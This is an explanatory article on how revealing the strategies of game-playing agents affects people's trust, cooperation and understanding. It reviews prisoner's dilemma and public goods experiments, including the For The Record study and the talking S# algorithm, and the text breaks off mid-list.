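# Revealing the strategies of game-playing agents to people, and how it changes their judgements

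## What counts as revealing an agent's strategy

Artificial agents are computer programs or robots that choose moves in a game. They play with and against people in board games, video games and the small money games that economists use to study cooperation. Each agent follows a rule for choosing its moves, but people normally see only the moves. Strategy disclosure means giving people information about the rule. The agent can state its rule in words, an experimenter can announce it before play, software can explain or summarise the agent's play, or people can read the whole rule. Researchers in robotics, human-computer interaction and experimental economics study how disclosure changes how much people trust, like and understand the agent, how willing they are to cooperate with it, and what results they get.

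### Games, strategies and policies

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. An action is a single move at one point in the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that compares the vocabulary of game theory with that of machine learning, uses a standard two-player example. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the points are as follows.

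| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment with the game in 1950, when they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in a row.

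The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In one version, four players each hold ten tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. Each token contributed returns only half a token to its contributor, so each player does better by keeping it. But each player finishes with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with only 10 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player finishes with 25 tokens and the others with 15. Games like these two, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

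A strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation the game can reach, including those that never arise. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards, a strategy is called a policy, and it maps each state of the game to an action or to probabilities of actions. Garrido-Merchán describes both as "a complete contingent plan". Many learning agents work out their policy from Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. A strategy may fit into one sentence, or it may consist of more numbers than a person could read.

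In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. An unconditional cooperator cooperates every round, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then always defects.

### Why moves do not give the strategy away

Suppose a person and an agent have both cooperated for five rounds. The agent could be following any of these three strategies, because all three prescribe the same five moves. The person then defects in round 6 and goes back to cooperating.

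| | Rounds 1–5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Grim trigger | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

The unconditional cooperator behaves differently from tit-for-tat and grim trigger in round 7. Those two differ only in round 8, and only because the person went back to cooperating in round 7.

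The same record of five friendly rounds could come from any of three agents, each of which calls for a different reply. Suppose the payoffs are those above and there is a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Against an unconditional cooperator, a person earns most by defecting every time, which brings 12.5 points on average, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is best, since defecting brings only 6.5. Against tit-for-tat, Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which brings about 7.8.

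A player can learn more about an opponent's strategy by defecting as a test, but doing so may lower the player's own score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer, Li, who was preparing an entry for a tournament of prisoner's dilemma programs and knew an opening that would identify many familiar strategies within three moves. The opening began with a defection, which would have ended all cooperation with grim trigger. Li had the program play tit-for-tat for six rounds instead and accepted that it could not tell apart any two strategies that never defect first. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) make the same point about human players and suggest that some may randomise their moves partly to learn about the other side.

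Experts with complete records and statistical tools run into the problem too. Romero and Rosokha describe two analyses of the same experimental data that started from different lists of candidate strategies. One attributed tit-for-tat to 55 per cent of the players, while the other attributed a partly random strategy called Semi-Grim to 90 per cent. Romero and Rosokha then had people write down their strategies as if-then rules with probabilities attached. Nobody wrote down Semi-Grim, but when Romero and Rosokha applied the second analysis's method to the same people's moves, it still ranked Semi-Grim among the most popular strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) ran a similar check in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that statistical methods recovered the strategies fairly well, but only under certain conditions.

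Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, showed 46 people records of ten-round games and asked them to draw, as a small flow diagram, the strategy that had most likely produced one player's moves. Participants earned money for each round that their diagram fitted, and they could test it as often as they liked before submitting. When the player had cooperated throughout, despite several defections by the other side, 40 of the 46 drew an unconditional cooperator. When the record came from tit-for-tat, 23 drew tit-for-tat. Another record fitted grim trigger, tit-for-tat and a rule of cooperating exactly four times equally well, and 21 people drew grim trigger, 11 tit-for-tat and one the counting rule. Participants also earned a bonus if their diagram matched someone else's in the room, so some may have drawn what they expected others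 to draw. Even so, the result suggests that when several strategies fit a record, people guess, and often choose the harshest.

### Five things to disclose

"Transparency" in this literature can refer to quite different kinds of information. At least five matter for games, and the examples below show that each implies little about the others.

| What people learn | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
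| That the player is a machine | "Your partner is a computer program." | Everything about how it plays |
| How strong it is | "It beats 95 per cent of human players." | How it wins |
| Its current move | "I will cooperate this round." | What it would do after a defection |
| Its strategy | "I start by cooperating, then copy your last move." | Why it follows this rule |
| Its reasons | "I defected because you defected." | Whether it will ever cooperate again |

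Experiments on the first two, identity and strength, are common, and their results say little by themselves about disclosing a rule of play.

A few words can determine whether an agent reveals a single move or a strategy. In *Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork* (Tulli, Correia and colleagues, 2019), some agents in a public goods game announced only the investment they were about to make, while others said, "My plan is to always improve the instrument." The second statement reveals a strategy because "always" makes it a rule for the whole game.

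Giving a reason for a move can reveal part of an agent's strategy. "I defected because you defected" reveals part of a rule, but an agent playing either tit-for-tat or grim trigger could truthfully say it. A reason may also concern the goal behind a move. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues built an agent that searched rooms for coloured blocks with a human partner. Without explanations, the agent reported where it was going. With them, it added the purpose, such as looking for an orange block. The explanations did not cover how the agent decided between searching for blocks and delivering them. Harbers and colleagues suggest that information about the agent's strategies might have made the explanations more useful.

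A disclosure can also be false. An agent's statement about its own plans is often cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked at the time. An experimenter's announcement of the agent's program carries more authority, so people may react differently to the same statement depending on who makes it.

### The three levels of agent transparency

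The framework that researchers most often borrow to sort such information comes from military robotics. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, asked what the operator of an autonomous vehicle needs to know in order to decide whether to step in. They started from an older theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Their model, known as SAT, sorts what an agent can convey into three matching levels:

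- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it takes into account when it plans.
- Level 3 covers its projections: the consequences it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The three levels in SAT are separate kinds of information, whereas each level in the older theory builds on the one below. An operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. An updated account by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describes the three levels as independent.

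Strategy disclosure does not fit neatly into any one of the three levels. Tulli and colleagues place their agents' statements at all three, because the statements describe a plan, they include the decision process, and people can project the strategy forward. That seems generous. A statement such as "my plan is to always improve the instrument" belongs at level 1, since it announces a plan, even though the plan covers every round. A statement reaches level 2 only when its rule contains a condition. "I cooperate only if you do" at least identifies what the agent takes into account, but neither statement explains why the agent plays that way. A person who knows the rule can work out the agent's future moves, but the agent has not given the level 3 information of who it expects to win or how sure it is. Strategy disclosure is best thought of as a level 1 plan that covers all situations, from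 which people can work out some of what belongs at levels 2 and 3.

Chen and colleagues also warn that transparency should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches an agent's reliability, and should not be expected always to raise trust. An operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Likewise, someone who learns that a partner in a game plans to defect every round should trust that partner less, and a drop in trust ratings would show that the disclosure had worked.

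### Teammates, opponents and spectators

The observer is the person who judges the agent, and their relationship to the agent affects what a disclosure is useful for.

A teammate wants to coordinate with the agent. In the block-searching task of Harbers and colleagues, the two partners could not see each other, and they lost time whenever both searched the same room or fetched the same colour. When the agent reported only its observations and actions, 10 of 16 participants said it gave too little information, while 15 of 16 found the amount just right when it also reported its goals.

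An opponent wants to know an agent's strategy to beat it. Once the opponent knows the strategy, and as long as it stays fixed, the game becomes a one-person planning problem. Garrido-Merchán reduces play against tit-for-tat to two states, one in which the tit-for-tat agent is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect, and computes the best action in each. An agent's designer therefore has a good reason to keep its strategy secret in a purely competitive game.

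Social dilemmas fall between these cases, because a player can gain either by cooperating with a partner or by exploiting it. An agent that would punish defection may profit from letting people know it, whereas an unconditional cooperator that reveals its strategy invites defection. Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments of prisoner's dilemma programs in the early 1980s, attributed tit-for-tat's victories partly to its clarity, which presumably made it easy for others to predict and cooperate with. Later tournaments weakened that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit-for-tat came only fourteenth of fifty in the closest repetition of Axelrod's set-up, and that the two highest-scoring programs were far more complicated. But those contests were between programs, and a simple rule may matter more when the other players are people.

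Spectators have no points at stake, but they may want to follow the play, learn from it, or decide which of two agents to use for some later job. Unlike players, they cannot defect to see what happens. They see only the situations the game produces, as did the people who read the records of Cusson and Engle-Warnick. A disclosed strategy can show them what an agent would do in situations that never arise.

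### How researchers measure the effect

The most common measure is the rating scale. Tulli and colleagues measured trust with seven statements that participants rated on a seven-point scale from total disagreement to total agreement. They measured group identification, the sense of belonging to a team with the agents, with seven-point ratings of how alike the team members were, how much solidarity participants felt and how satisfied they were with the group. Participants rated the agents' likeability on five-point scales between opposites such as "unfriendly" and "friendly".

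Ratings measure how people feel about an agent. Researchers measure what people know about it by testing their mental model, which is a person's own picture of how the agent works. They usually ask people to predict what the agent will do next, or what it would do in a new situation, and compare the answers with what the agent really does. A third approach is to record behaviour, such as how often people cooperate, how many points they earn, or how fast a team finishes.

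These measures sometimes improve together. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched for threats while following a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display covered all three SAT levels, participants predicted the robot's future state better than with level 1 alone or levels 1 and 2, and they also reported more trust in it. The measures did not improve together in the study by Harbers and colleagues. Participants rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 when it explained itself and 5.1 when it did not, but the teams took almost the same time, 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in speed.

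Harbers and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap, some of which apply well beyond their task. Reading explanations takes time, which can cancel what people gain from them. Participants may already have assumed that the agent was cooperative, so the explanations confirmed what they were doing anyway. The task may also have been so simple that people could deduce the agent's reasons from its moves. Incentives add another reason in social dilemmas, where a person may defect because they are confident that the agent will cooperate. People can also predict an agent without liking it. Grim trigger, for example, is one of the easiest strategies to predict, but few people would call it friendly. Feeling that one understands an agent doesn't prove that one can predict it, so a rating of understanding cannot replace a test of prediction.

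In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of the agent, and researchers compare the groups. This suits studies of strategy disclosure because participants who have been told a strategy can't be made to forget it before the next game. An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if disclosure raised trust in one strategy by a point and lowered trust in another by a point, the changes would cancel out in the average even though disclosure affected both. Tulli and colleagues tested three strategies, each with and without disclosure, in a between-subjects design. They found that the effect of disclosure on trust depended on the strategy, but found no effect of disclosure on how often people cooperated.

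## Teammates that state their strategy in a public goods game

In the experiment by Tulli and colleagues, one person and two artificial agents played a five-round public goods game, and for some participants the agents stated their strategy. According to the abstract, stating the strategy improved people's opinions of agents that played tit-for-tat or a more selfish strategy, and lowered their opinions of agents that always cooperated. That would be a problem for anyone who builds generous agents and wants to disclose their strategy. But there is only modest evidence that disclosure helps selfish agents, and even weaker evidence that it hurts generous ones.

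### How For The Record works

In the game For The Record, the three players are musicians in a band that makes one album per round. *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, by Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, gives the full rules. Each player starts with one point in instrument skill and none in marketing. To make an album, each player rolls one six-sided die per instrument point, and the band adds up the results. Two twenty-sided dice then set the market value, or three in rounds 4 and 5, when the band enters the international market. If the band's total equals or exceeds the market value, the album is a hit, and each player takes either a standard payment of 3,000 or whatever they earn by rolling one die per marketing point. If the album fails, nobody earns anything, and after three failures the band loses the game and all its money.

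At the start of each round after the first, each player adds one point to one skill. Improving the instrument counts as cooperating because it helps the whole band, while improving marketing counts as defecting because it raises only that player's income from a hit. Each player makes this choice four times. The averages below are calculated from the odds of the dice rolls.

| Round | Market value | Band's total if everyone improves their instrument | If one player improves only marketing | If everyone improves only marketing |
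|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 42 | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 10.5 |

If one player puts every point into marketing, the band still has a fair chance in the later rounds, as long as the other two keep contributing. If all three do it, the band will almost certainly collapse. A contribution brings a return only if it helps lift the band over a threshold that nobody knows in advance, whereas in the standard public goods game every token contributed returns something to the group. Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019), in *For The Record*, compare this with group hunting and climate agreements, which also fail unless enough people contribute.

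Tulli and colleagues fixed the dice rolls so that every team won. They paid participants 4 dollars for taking part, so selfish play could raise someone's score but apparently not their pay.

### What the agents told people

Both agents on a team followed the same strategy. Cooperative agents improved their instrument every round. Individualistic agents improved it only after a failed album, and otherwise improved their marketing. Tit-for-tat agents cooperated only if the person did. In the disclosure groups, the agents described their strategy in speech bubbles as they chose which skill to improve.

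| Strategy | Opening words | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | "My strategy is" or "My plan is" | "to always improve the instrument" |
| Individualistic | "My plan is" | "to improve my marketing skill only when the album success", or "to improve my instrument skill only when the album fails" |
| Tit-for-tat | "My strategy is" | to add to the agent's own instrument "only when you also improve your instrument", or the same rule for marketing |

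The agents in the comparison groups also talked, announcing their current move as they chose it with sentences such as "I will put one more point on my instrument". The experiment therefore compares stating a strategy with stating a move. This is a strength, because a difference between the groups can't be due simply to one set of agents talking about its play. But the results don't show what happens when an otherwise silent agent starts to explain itself.

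How much people learned from the disclosure depended on the strategy. Cooperative agents in the comparison groups announced the same move four times, so an attentive player could guess their rule. The other two rules contain a condition, which is harder to spot in four moves. Disclosure should therefore matter least for the cooperative agents, so the reported drop in trust in them is surprising.

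Tulli and colleagues did not report any test of whether people understood the rule. Their check questions were about the game, such as how many dice determine the international market value. However, they kept the key speech bubbles on screen twice as long as the others. They also told participants beforehand that they were interested in how people perceive the two agents' strategies, so people in the comparison groups also had a reason to look for a pattern.

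### No visible effect on cooperation

Tulli and colleagues recruited 120 people, 20 for each of the six combinations of strategy and disclosure. They excluded anyone who did not finish, misreported the game's score or wrongly answered the questions about the rules. That left 80 people, 52 with disclosure and 28 without.

They had predicted that disclosure would make people cooperate more, partly because of earlier research on "transparency" in social dilemmas. But the review they cite, Fiala and Suetens (2017), *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, is about disclosing past choices and payoffs rather than strategies. The agents in both halves of the experiment announced their choices, so people had much of that information whether or not they learned the strategy.

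The prediction did not come true. Out of four choices, people defected 1.11 times on average with cooperative agents, 1.06 times with tit-for-tat agents and 1.70 times with individualistic agents. Disclosure made no detectable difference to these numbers (p = 0.573), and its effect did not detectably vary with the strategy (p = 0.997). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The difference between strategies was not significant either (p = 0.072), although Tulli and colleagues suggest that people may have reciprocated the agents' behaviour to some extent.

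The experiment could detect only a large change in behaviour. Given how much people's scores varied, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 defections, which is more than half the average number of defections with cooperative or tit-for-tat agents. People did not visibly take advantage of the cooperative agents, even though the agents' statement made it clear that people could defect and still count on their help. Perhaps this was because no money was at stake. A later section covers some experiments in which unconditional cooperators do badly when people know their exact rule.

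### Trust and belonging

The ratings did change. The table gives the mean scores for trust and group identification, both out of 7.

| Agents' strategy | Trust: move only | Trust: strategy stated | Group identification: move only | Group identification: strategy stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 5.98 | 4.90 | 5.19 | 4.15 |
| Individualistic | 3.81 | 4.89 | 3.32 | 5.06 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.95 | 5.51 | 3.98 | 5.27 |

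Trust in the cooperative agents was 1.08 points lower with disclosure, and trust in the individualistic agents was 1.08 points higher. These differences largely cancelled out, so disclosure had no significant effect on trust overall (p = 0.563). The interaction between disclosure and strategy was significant for trust (p = 0.026) and group identification (p = 0.017).

Disclosing the strategies also narrowed the gaps between them. People who heard only the current move trusted the cooperative agents over two points more than the individualistic ones, while people who heard the strategy trusted both equally. This is odd if the aim is calibrated trust, since a partner who always contributes is surely more dependable than one who stops whenever things go well.

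Participants' ratings of how natural and human-like the agents' strategies were followed a similar pattern. The interaction was again significant (p = 0.033), and Tulli and colleagues describe a downward trend with disclosure for cooperative agents and an upward one for individualistic agents. But participants liked the individualistic agents least whether or not the strategy was disclosed. So people who knew the individualistic agents' rule seem to have trusted them more without liking them more.

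### How far the numbers hold up

Showing that disclosure had an effect for a particular strategy requires a separate comparison for that strategy, because a significant interaction alone does not establish it. Tulli and colleagues report only one significant follow-up comparison, in which people identified more with individualistic agents that stated their strategy than with those that did not (p = 0.002). The differences in group identification were not significant for cooperative agents (p = 0.206) or tit-for-tat agents (p = 0.084). They report no significant follow-up differences for trust or human-likeness.

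The trust results are closer to statistical significance than that suggests. The published means and standard deviations allow a simple comparison for each strategy, and the same method reproduces the published group identification results almost exactly. The p-values for trust are about 0.02 for individualistic agents, just over 0.05 for cooperative agents and about 0.2 for tit-for-tat. A standard correction for three comparisons would raise the first to about 0.05. This gives some reason to believe that disclosure raised trust in the individualistic agents, and a hint that it lowered trust in the cooperative ones.

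In the abstract, Tulli and colleagues state as a finding that disclosure by an unconditional cooperator "negatively affects the measured dimensions", but in the discussion they acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant and call for further investigation. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the result is stronger than it is.

The apparent harm to cooperative agents also depends on very few people. The high trust score of 5.98 comes from six participants, and a seventh who rated trust at 3 would have lowered it to about 5.6.

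The reported group sizes do not add up either. With disclosure, 13 people played with cooperative agents, 17 with individualistic agents and 9 with tit-for-tat agents. Without disclosure, the numbers were 6, 13 and 11. That makes 69 people, but the analysis was supposed to cover 80. The 11 is probably a misprint for 9, because the paper gives a tit-for-tat total of 18 and the standard errors also fit 9. The total would then be 67, leaving 13 people unaccounted for, all in the disclosure half.

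The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which reflect how many people and groups went into an analysis, fit 80 people in seven groups, with three strategies tested without disclosure and four with it. It looks as though the analysis included a fourth strategy that the paper never describes, although recruiting 20 people for each of six conditions would not have allowed for one. This should not affect the interactions much, because they depend on the strategies that appeared both with and without disclosure. But the reported differences between strategies may be partly due to agents using the fourth strategy.

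A more serious problem is that Tulli and colleagues collected the data with and without disclosure separately, from different batches of Mechanical Turk workers. They randomly assigned people to strategies, but not to disclosure. If one batch had been more trusting, trust would have shifted in the same direction for all three strategies, but it didn't. Uneven exclusions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Only 6 of the 20 people recruited to play with cooperative agents without disclosure remained in the analysis, compared with 17 of the 20 who played with individualistic agents that stated their strategy. The 6 who remained may have been unusual in ways that affected their ratings.

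A separate abstract with the same title as the paper by Tulli and colleagues adds to this worry. It describes two Mechanical Turk studies, the first on the agents' strategy and the second on their transparency, which fits the separate data collection. The full sample produced few significant results. The "promising results" for the interaction came from a sample filtered by how well participants understood the game. The filter is defensible, since someone who has misread the rules would struggle to understand a strategy described in terms of instruments and marketing, but it makes the main finding depend on which participants were excluded.

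### Why a stated rule might help selfish agents

Suppose the pattern is real, and consider a player whose band has just had a hit and whose two teammates both put their next point into marketing. If the teammates state only the move, it looks like greed. If they add that they do this only after a success, the player can see the move as part of a rule that also commits them to helping when the band is in trouble.

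Disclosure could have helped the individualistic agents in two ways. People may be more forgiving of selfish behaviour when it follows a rule, whatever the rule is. Or they may have responded to the rule's content, which showed that the agents were less selfish than they looked. Testing an agent that always improves its marketing and says so would help distinguish these explanations. Trust in that agent should rise when it states its strategy if having a rule is enough, but stay the same or fall if the content matters, because the rule wouldn't make the agent look any less selfish.

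The guaranteed win may also have helped. Correia and colleagues had 70 employees of an energy company play For The Record with two robots, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. The robots announced their moves but not their strategies. The researchers again fixed the dice, so that half of the participants won and half lost. After a loss, 34 of 35 people chose the cooperative robot as a partner for a future game. After a win, people split 21 to 14, which is not significantly different from an even split. People who lost blamed the defecting robot's strategy most, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for bad luck.

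People didn't much mind selfish teammates as long as the team won, and every team in the disclosure experiment won. On a losing team, a stated plan to invest in marketing after every hit might sound like an admission of selfishness. Repeating the experiment with losing teams would be an easy way to test this.

### Why it might hurt generous ones

Tulli and colleagues tentatively suggest that human-likeness dropped because the unconditional cooperator, by stating its strategy, may have revealed that it was not playing optimally or as a human probably would. They admit that this does not explain the group measures. An agent that gives up its own profit for the band is bad at making money for itself, but its teammates have no obvious reason to trust it less.

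Results from the same game suggest that unconditional cooperation is unusual. Only 8 of the 70 people who played with the robots improved their instrument every time. Another 24 improved their instrument, then marketing, then instrument, then marketing. In that study the first four albums were a failure, a hit, a failure and a hit, so these choices match the individualistic rule, although people who were just alternating would have made the same ones. Participants who heard the individualistic agents' plan may have recognised it as how they would play themselves.

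However, people do not seem to find generous play foolish when they see only the moves. The best evidence comes from *The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), in which people on Mechanical Turk played For The Record with two agents that communicated through speech bubbles, one always cooperative and one always selfish. This was close to the set-up without disclosure in the experiment by Tulli and colleagues. The 41 participants who passed the attention checks rated the cooperative agent's competence at 6.3 out of 7 and the selfish agent's at 3.4, and 40 of them chose the cooperative agent for future games. The contrast with a selfish teammate probably made the cooperative agent look better. Even so, if generosity looks naive, it must be because people learn from the disclosure that the agent would keep giving no matter what anyone else did.

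If that were the explanation, cooperative agents should also have seemed less intelligent once they stated their strategy. Tulli and colleagues measured perceived intelligence, and tit-for-tat agents scored highest at 6.11, ahead of cooperative agents at 5.39 and individualistic agents at 5.23. (The paper describes this as a five-point scale, which cannot be right because all three scores are above five.) They report no significant interaction with disclosure (p = 0.179). But the test statistic for that result, 3.632, is slightly larger than the 3.585 that gave p = 0.033 for human-likeness in a test of the same form. A larger statistic should give a smaller p-value, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the paper can't settle whether disclosure made cooperative agents seem less intelligent.

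Another possibility is that players give an agent less credit for kindness once it states a rule. A player who sees a teammate contribute repeatedly may read each contribution as a choice, perhaps as a friendly response to their own play. Once the agent says that it always contributes, the player learns that their own behaviour had no effect. The tit-for-tat statement, the only one of the three that mentions "you", implies that the agent responds to what the player does. This would explain why the cooperative agents fell from first to last in group identification while the tit-for-tat agents rose to the top. Unlike the idea of a non-optimal strategy, it would also account for the group measures.

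An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having the cooperative agent give a reason for its strategy. If the agent said that it always improves its instrument because the band earns more that way, it should seem less naive, but its contributions would still not be a response to the player. If it said that it contributes because it wants this particular team to succeed, it might recover some of its rating for kindness without seeming more intelligent. Researchers could also tell some participants that the unconditional cooperator is a person. If people rate the strategy lower because it doesn't seem human, this label should change their ratings.

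Chance remains a perfectly good explanation for the cooperative agents, given that one side of the comparison consists of six people.

### Follow-up studies

A search of later work up to December 2026 found no replication of the experiment, though one may exist. The closest studies vary something else. *Walk the Talk!*, by Correia, Chandra and colleagues, used For The Record to study robots that criticise selfish players while playing either generously or selfishly themselves. *Game Theory to Study Cooperation in Human-Robot Mixed Groups*, by Pusceddu, Mongile and colleagues (2025), used a public goods game with a humanoid robot, iCub, that always cooperates, always free-rides or plays tit-for-tat, which is nearly the same set of strategies as in the original experiment.

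A replication would need only about 20 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference in trust for a single strategy, if ratings varied as much as they did here. Detecting a half-point difference would take nearly 80 per group. Tulli and colleagues recruited 20 per group, which could have been enough to detect an effect of the size they report if so many participants had not failed the checks.

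## Announced plans, and whether the agent keeps to them

Tulli and colleagues could write their agents' statements in advance because each agent followed one simple rule for the whole game. Many agents learn and switch strategies as they play, so their designers need a way to generate statements from the agent's current strategy. People then have to decide whether to believe those statements. Nothing binds an agent to the plans it announces, so the value of an announcement depends on whether the agent follows it.

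### How S# puts its plans into words

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) introduced S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a learning algorithm that plays repeated two-player games and talks while it plays. It builds on an older algorithm, S++, which performed best in the paper's comparison of 25 algorithms across a wide range of simple games. Most learning algorithms store what they learn as numbers that are hard to put into words. S++ is easier to explain because it chooses from a small set of ready-made strategies, called experts, most of which rest on an idea people can recognise, such as offering a fair split and punishing anyone who breaks it.

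S# works in six steps:

1. Before the game, it uses the payoffs to compute its experts.
2. It estimates the most that each expert could earn and drops those that fall short of its aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it currently believes it can achieve.
3. It checks which of the remaining experts fit the last plan that its partner proposed. If none fit, it sets the proposal aside.
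4. It picks one of the experts that are left, looking for one that is good enough rather than the best.
5. It follows that expert for a few rounds. The expert determines both its moves and its messages.
6. It adjusts its aspiration level towards what it actually earned, then returns to step 2.

The first step gives S# plans it can state. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, S# looks for the pair of moves that maximises a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs. Equal weights lead to mutual cooperation, with 3 points each. A weight of 0.9 on its own payoff gives S# 5 points and its partner none, and a weight of 0.1 gives the reverse. S# also considers alternating between two of these outcomes.

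It keeps five compromises from these possibilities, some fairer than others, and builds two experts from each. One expert always plays its side of the compromise, so it cooperates unconditionally if the compromise is mutual cooperation. The other is a trigger strategy that also punishes a partner who deviates. Unlike grim trigger, it stops punishing once the partner has lost more than they gained by deviating. The remaining three strategies in the set include a simple learning algorithm.

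For each expert, S# also builds a small state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Events in the game trigger a change of state and a message. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) sort the messages into 15 categories, for events such as choosing a new plan, rejecting a proposal, noticing that the partner has defected and finishing a punishment. Each category contains one or more set phrases. The events concern fairness, expectations, punishment and forgiveness, so the same system works in many games with only the names of the moves changed.

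### A short exchange

Oudah and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 60 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. The person cooperates by playing A, and the agent by playing X. The exchange below is invented, but its phrases come from a version of S# that speaks without emotion. The agent is following the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation.

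| Round | Event | Agent's message | Person | Agent | Points (person, agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New plan | "Let's always play AX", "u will get punished if u don't follow this plan" | cooperates | cooperates | 60, 60 |
| 2 | Satisfied with the last round | None | defects | cooperates | 100, 0 |
| 3 | Partner defected and profited | "that was not what I expected", "I will punish u for this" | cooperates | defects | 0, 100 |
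| 4 | Punishment over | "I punished u", "I am done punishing u" | cooperates | cooperates | 60, 60 |

The person earned 100 points in rounds 2 and 3 together, less than the 120 they would have earned by cooperating steadily, so the agent stops punishing. If the person had defected in round 3 as well, they would have earned 120 points, as much as steady cooperation would have earned them, so the agent would have punished for another round.

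From these messages, the person learns a good part of the strategy, including what the agent offers and that it will punish a deviation. The person does not learn how long a punishment lasts, or that the agent may switch to a different expert after a few rounds. The word "always" therefore describes the agent's current plan but does not bind the agent to it.

Honest talk can leave an agent open to exploitation, so S# has two safeguards. It talks less when its partner keeps ignoring its proposals. In the set-up that Oudah and colleagues describe, the agent's chance of speaking starts at 100 per cent and falls by ten percentage points for each of the first nine proposals the partner ignores. S# also listens less to a partner who proposes plans and then doesn't follow them.

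### Cooperation with and without talk

In the main test by Crandall and colleagues, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S#, through a computer that hid the partner's identity. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken (in which both players do badly if neither backs down) and the Alternator Game (in which they do best by taking turns). In some conditions, players could send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. People did not cooperate very often without messages, either with S# or with each other. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled when they could send messages, whether the partner was S# or a person.

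People therefore gained about as much from talking with S# as from talking with each other, even though S# sent more threats and hostile messages and people sent more praise. Participants did not rate S# detectably differently from human partners on intelligence or on how clear its intentions were, and many could not tell which they had played. But according to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which describes later work with the algorithm, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk, although it still cooperates well with other machines.

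When two copies of S# could talk to each other, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute this gap to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating partway through, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable number broke some of their commitments. S# typically carried out the plans it proposed, because the same expert produces its messages and its moves. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest as S#. The estimate assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved the same, which seems unlikely, since people would probably respond to a more reliable partner.

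### Stating a plan or just talking

The messages in that test included proposals, threats, praise and complaints, so the result does not show which of these mattered. Oudah and colleagues ran two studies that help separate their effects. In the first, 96 people at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each played four 50-round games for money. These were the three games described above and a fourth, called Endless, which had a cooperative outcome that paid the agent more than the person. Participants did not know whether their partners were people or machines.

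Half the participants played with S# and the other half with EEE#. EEE# uses the same experts, but it usually follows whichever one it predicts will earn the most and sometimes tries one at random. After a partner exploited it, EEE# retaliated in the next round 27 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for S#.

Each participant also met four ways of talking, one in each game:

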